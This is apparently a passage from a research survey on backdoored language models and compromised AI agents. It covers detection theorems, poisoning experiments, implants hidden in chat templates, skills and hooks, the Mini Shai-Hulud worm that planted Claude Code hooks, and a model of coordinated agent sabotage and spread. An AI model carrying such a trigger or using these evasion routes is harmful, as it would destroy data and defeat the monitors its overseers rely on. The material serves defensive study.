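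Fine-tuning won't necessarily remove a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, although an owner would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Verifying that the trainer used the declared data and algorithm isn't enough either, because the trainer falsifies only the random numbers. A replayable training run would also need random numbers that the trainer couldn't choose.

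The bank can defend itself without finding the backdoor. It can add random noise to several copies of each application and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. If it had worked on all lattices, it would have removed the main reason to believe the Fourier backdoor is hidden.

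The new algorithm attacks structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two standard problems on such lattices, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. However, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only when the structured parts are far larger than those used in current encryption standards.

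The Fourier backdoor relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. CIRG doesn't discuss backdoors, but its assessment implies the Fourier backdoor's assumption still stands. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but an improved attack would affect this proof only if it worked without the special structure. The ReLU backdoor doesn't depend on lattices, and an attacker who uses signatures can switch to another signature scheme if one fails.

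### Checking one input at a time

The bank has to judge the model before anyone uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender checks each input as it arrives. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
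3. The attacker replaces $f$ with $f^*$, which gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the ordinary and altered functions could swap roles and the defender would have no way to tell them apart. In a related result, Pichler and colleagues proved in 2024 that no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack, except when there are very few possible inputs.

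With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The letter $d$ stands for the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of answers.

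The formula implies that a rarer trigger is easier to catch, because the defender can learn the function's normal behavior without learning the backdoor. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $d$ is 100 and each sample has 200,000 inputs, at most 20% of samples would contain an altered answer and, by the proof, the defender has about a 99.85% chance of winning.

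A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions or more, so the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any type of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples.

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense is impossible for programs in general if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same and are about the same size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger and scrambles the result. The defender then can't efficiently tell whether the answer on that input is the original one.

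Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each path. Suppose a tree has 1,000 paths and all inputs are equally likely. At most one input in a million follows any given path with 20 or more questions, so fewer than 0.1% of inputs follow any path that long. A backdoor that changes the answer for only one input in a trillion nearly always needs a path at least that long. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs 20 or more. This is a simple form of interpretability with a proven error rate, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a language model.

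### Kaneko's argument about poisoning

Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training, and Christiano and colleagues assume one who chooses the altered function directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this weaker attacker can't plant a trigger rule protected the way a digital signature is.

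The proof is short. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's set of labeled examples. If the backdoor works, the trained model produces the payload when $V(x) = 1$ and not otherwise. Watching the model therefore reveals the value of $V$:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ produces the payload on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

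The training run has thus learned the trigger rule from labeled examples, and a defender with as many examples could learn it by running the same training. If no efficient program can learn the rule, training can't plant it either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret coefficient, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how accurately the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction followed each rule in Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing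 would score 50%.

| Triggered examples | Simple rule, backdoor | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, backdoor | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The defender did almost as well as the attacker on the simple rule, and both failed on the hard one. But the four models memorized many of their training examples for the hard rule, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on those examples. An attacker could therefore still use some of those exact inputs as triggers, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could find them.

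The theorem's main limitation is that the defender needs labeled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an attack, but by then the defender has already found a way to set off the backdoor. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if several strings were all present. The defender used a search tool to propose likely triggers and watched which ones worked. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with exact labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search tool was given the payload, which an inspector usually wouldn't know.

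### Do the theorems conflict?

The theorems are compatible because they give the attacker and defender different powers.

| Result | Attacker controls | Defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | The model | Can't find a working trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, simple networks | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Can't tell that a backdoor exists |
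| Christiano and colleagues, general programs | The altered function | The function and one input | Can't tell whether the input is a trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues, learnable functions | The altered function | The function and one input | Can usually tell, if the trigger is rare enough |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | Weights and labeled triggered inputs | Can reconstruct the trigger rule |

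An inspector can't detect the Fourier backdoor in advance, but anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can easily reconstruct the backdoor. Subtracting one version of the input from the other gives $k$, which then works on every input.

None of these results settles whether a defender with no triggered examples can always detect a backdoor planted by poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces, but they base this on existing detection methods and haven't proved it. Khilar identified trigger tokens from weights, which fits that view, although some attacks evaded the method.

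A buyer who doesn't trust a model's supplier therefore can't rely on inspection alone, while a developer worried about poisoned web pages faces a weaker attacker.

### Training data and agent memory

Kaneko's theorem covers data poisoned through its labels, including pairs of better and worse answers. It doesn't cover training text optimized to plant a trigger that never appears in that text, as in the Winter Soldier experiments. The theorem also doesn't identify which documents to remove. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, running the attacker's procedure again could mean repeating the whole pretraining run.

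Other defenses have been proved to limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. Christiano and colleagues trace their voting method to earlier defenses of this kind. In one version, a developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so each document can affect only one model. If 1,001 models vote 800 to 201 for an answer, an attacker would need at least 300 poisoned documents to reverse it, more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. But each model would learn from only about a thousandth of the data, so this would be a very poor way to build a language model.

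None of these theorems is about agent memory, but the limits on checking programs apply to an agent's memory too if it saves a program there as a skill.

Verification may be more useful for the harness, which is ordinary code. If the harness reliably labels each note with its source, a developer could try to prove that the harness never lets a note from an outside document determine where the agent sends files. The proof would hold regardless of the note's content or the model's response, but it would cover only that one kind of harm.

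## What happens when a trigger spans several parts of a system?

An agent depends on several files besides its model weights and memory. Any of these other files can contain an implant, which a scan of the weights or memory wouldn't find.

One of these files is the *chat template*. A language model reads one continuous text, so most chat models come with a small program that joins the standing instructions and the conversation into that text. The program can contain conditions, so it could implement the greeting rule by adding "Greet the user with 'Good to see you'" to the instructions from 2030 on, without any change to the developer's original weights. Matsuoka cites only one related case as evidence for this hiding place. In July 2026, an AI agent used a template in a dataset's settings to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

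A *skill* is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. People share skills in public registries. Matsuoka reports that Liu, Chen and colleagues checked 98,380 of them in 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. They ran only the skills that had looked suspicious in a first screening, so the true number may be higher.

A *startup file* holds instructions that the harness loads at the start of every session. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as when a session opens. An instruction in a startup file takes effect only if the model follows it, but the harness runs a hook without any decision by the model.

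| Hiding place | Checks that cover it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Comparing it with the developer's original; testing the model with its template | Any scan of the weights alone |
| Skill | A malware scan of the scripts and a careful reading of the instructions | Scans of weights or saved notes |
| Startup file | Comparing it with an approved copy | Scans of weights or installed packages |
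| Hook | Listing every command the harness runs automatically | Scans of weights or notes, probes of the model's activity, logs of its tool calls |

### The worm that wrote hooks

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that infected the TanStack packages on 11 May 2026, used hooks so that it could keep running after the infected packages were removed. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) described the attack in detail the same day. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole passwords and access tokens. It also added a hook to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran the worm again at the start of every session. A similar entry for the editor Visual Studio Code ran it whenever someone opened the project folder.

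Replacing the infected package with a clean version would leave both entries in place. A scanner that checks only packages would then find nothing wrong. A colleague who copied the project could also get the hooks without installing the package.

In *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, Carlsen-Phelan describes a later wave, on 19 May, that infected about 323 packages. Its hooks ran before the user typed anything, with the agent's full permissions and no visible message. The worm also searched the computer for other projects and added the same hooks to them. Carlsen-Phelan presents the hooks as new in this wave, but Kurmi had described them eight days earlier. Carlsen-Phelan works for Sonar, which sells a scanner that looks for passwords in files, and acknowledges that the scanner wouldn't flag one of these hooks.

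Package scanning did work at the start of the attack. The attackers published all the malicious TanStack versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, reports that its scanner flagged them within minutes. The infected versions were easy to notice, since one package had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes. Kurmi recommends waiting a few days before installing any new version, to give scanners time to catch a worm like this. A short wait would not have helped with the NuGet packages, which stayed on the registry for at least ten months before anyone reported them.

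### Six conditions for harm

Matsuoka's model, published in August 2026, describes how one hidden rule could cause destruction across many agents at once. Matsuoka calls the scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders, and found no public record of a complete case. The harm needs six conditions, and the symbol $\wedge$ means "and":

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

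- $I$: somebody has planted an implant.
- $D$: the implant stays dormant and survives until its trigger arrives.
- $T$: something activates it.
- $A$: the harness gives the agent the authority to act.
- $W$: the action can reach something valuable.
- $U$: detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

A *cut set* is a group of conditions such that blocking all of them prevents the harm by every route. Each of the six conditions is a cut set by itself, because the harm needs all six. For example, backups that no agent can alter would block $U$. The agents might still delete some files, but the owner could restore them.

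Large-scale harm also requires reaching many agents, and Matsuoka considers three routes. In the first, the implant comes with a model or skill that many agents share. In the second, it enters later through something like a shared memory. Both routes also require a trigger to reach many of the agents. In the third, infected agents pass the implant or its trigger to others. The table shows which routes remain open when a defender blocks only some of the steps.

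| What the defender blocks | Shared release | Planted later | Agent to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected releases | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Triggers sent to many agents | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Spread between agents | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Triggers sent to many agents, and spread between agents | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Blocking what the last row lists would close every route, which makes it a cut set. Another cut set is to block infected releases, triggers planted later and spread between agents, all at once. A company that scans every model it downloads has therefore closed only one of these three routes.

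These conclusions follow from the definitions, so their value depends on whether the list of routes is complete and each block is total. In practice, controls let some attacks through. Matsuoka notes that blocking an implant, its dormancy or its trigger requires judging what text or weights mean, which no current method does reliably. Fixed rules can limit authority and protect backups more dependably. Using several controls helps if they fail independently, but a single stolen administrator password might defeat them all.

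Spread between agents is also easy to underestimate. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka supposes that each infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones on average. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 networked ones. The infection would die out in either group alone. With both groups together, the growth per generation is

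$$\rho = \frac{(0.75 + 0.45) + \sqrt{(0.75 - 0.45)^2 + 4 \times 0.40 \times 0.55}}{2} \approx 1.09,$$

so the infection grows by about 9% each time. A defender who tested each kind of agent separately would wrongly conclude that the whole system was safe.

### The same implant in four deployments

Matsuoka applies the model to four systems.

| Deployment | Protections | What an implant could still do |
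|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local computer | No tools, passwords, network access or lasting memory | Mislead the user, or persuade the user to pass on a secret |
| Isolated agent with tools | Disposable workspace, fixed startup files, no contact with other agents, a snapshot to restore | Destroy files in the workspace until the owner restores it |
| Networked fleet with shared memory | No separate recovery system; the agents share passwords, broad tools and editable skills | Destroy files across the fleet and reinfect agents after cleaning |
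| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, narrow permissions, protected backups | Cause an isolated failure |

The same backdoored model could run in all four, so a scan of its weights can't show how much damage it could do. The comparison is based on reasoning rather than tests, but some experimental evidence supports it. Matsuoka cites AgentWorm, a study of a self-spreading attack on the agent framework OpenClaw. When agents ran in a temporary sandbox, no infection chain ran to completion. The best warning in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. But of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read, none had the sandbox switched on.

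### Checking the action instead of the trigger

A harness can check each action just before running it. For example, it can block an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, whether the attempt results from a date, a secret phrase, a planted note or a backdoor from poisoned pretraining. The check doesn't need to find the trigger, because it depends only on whether the action is allowed. It can't stop a payload that consists only of words, such as biased advice, or one that stays within the agent's permissions.

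Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor to catch credential theft by their agents. A small classifier rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical without reading the conversation. A language model judge then reads the conversation around the flagged calls and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The researchers trained the classifier on 11,671 tool calls, none of which contained the payload, and tested the monitor on 10,007 other calls.

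| Setup | Payloads caught | False positive rate | Calls sent to judge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | None | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| GPT-5-nano judges critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

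Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the third setup, which lets through calls that raise only a warning. An agent that made 500 harmless calls a day would set off about nine false alarms under this setup, compared with about 82 under the classifier alone. The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use than in the test. The rates imply that about a third of the test calls were payloads, all of which went to the judge. Without payloads, about 16% of calls would go to the judge, and the average delay would be roughly 0.2 seconds.

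The perfect detection rates are limited evidence of how well the monitor works, because Pallakonda and colleagues tested it on only one upload command, placed in different conversations. The smallest judge also cleared two instances of the command that the classifier had flagged, so adding a weak judge can make detection worse.

The same study includes a test that people can run before using a model, which is to raise its *temperature*, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. This weakened the link between trigger and payload. At the highest setting, the backdoored models produced the payload on about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while clean models trained the same way never produced it in 12,000 tries. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger but must be able to recognize the payload, which the researchers did by searching for its exact text.

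An action check works only if every action passes through it. The harness ran Mini Shai-Hulud's hooks itself, so a monitor that covers only the model's tool calls would have missed them. Matsuoka says the check must cover background hooks, repeated attempts and changes to settings, among other things.

Strict limits also stop useful work. CaMeL is a system that separates the user's instructions from untrusted data and blocks unauthorized transfers. Matsuoka reports that it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while keeping its security guarantee. The agent would presumably have failed some of the other tasks without CaMeL too. Someone also has to write the permission rules and keep them current. Matsuoka warns that if the rules block too much, people switch them off or grant broad exceptions.

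Blocking the action leaves the implant in place. In the OpenClaw tests, filters could stop the payload while the planted instructions stayed in the startup file and spread to other agents. Those instructions could become harmful later if an owner loosened the permissions.

### Cleaning every store

If the owner replaces a model but keeps its memory, the harness gives the new model the same false note at the next session, and the new model may be even more likely to follow it than the old one was. Clearing only the memory leaves any backdoor in the weights. Unless investigators know where the implant is, the owner has to deal with every place that could hold one.

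| Place | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Replace them with a trusted version |
| Chat template and loading files | Reinstall them |
| Memory and document indexes | Rebuild them from records with known sources |
| Startup files | Restore an approved copy from outside the agent's reach |
| Skills, plugins and hooks | Remove them, rebuild the software that runs them, and change every password and token they could reach |
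| Current conversation | Clear it and quarantine the document or message that carried the trigger |

Before any of this, Matsuoka recommends revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping synchronization and making shared storage read-only. These steps limit the damage even if nobody knows where the implant is.

Mini Shai-Hulud, however, created an access token whose description warned that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer, and Kurmi reports that revoking it does trigger a wipe. Kurmi therefore advises isolating the machine and copying its disk before revoking anything. With Shai-Hulud 2.0, isolating the machine could have triggered a wipe, because the worm could start one when it lost access to both GitHub and npm. Switching the machine off and copying its disk would avoid both triggers, but would lose any evidence held only in RAM.

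Cleaned agents must not synchronize with infected ones, and Matsuoka advises restoring their network access in stages, after testing. Even a careful clean-up can miss something. If an owner has a 95% chance of properly cleaning each of the six places in the table, and the chances are independent, the chance of properly cleaning all six is $0.95^6$, or about 74%.

The TanStack attack affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company missed one token when it replaced its credentials, and the attackers used it to copy private code repositories, according to Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware*. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), Grafana Labs said its investigation found that the attackers had not got beyond its GitHub environment or reached customers' production systems.
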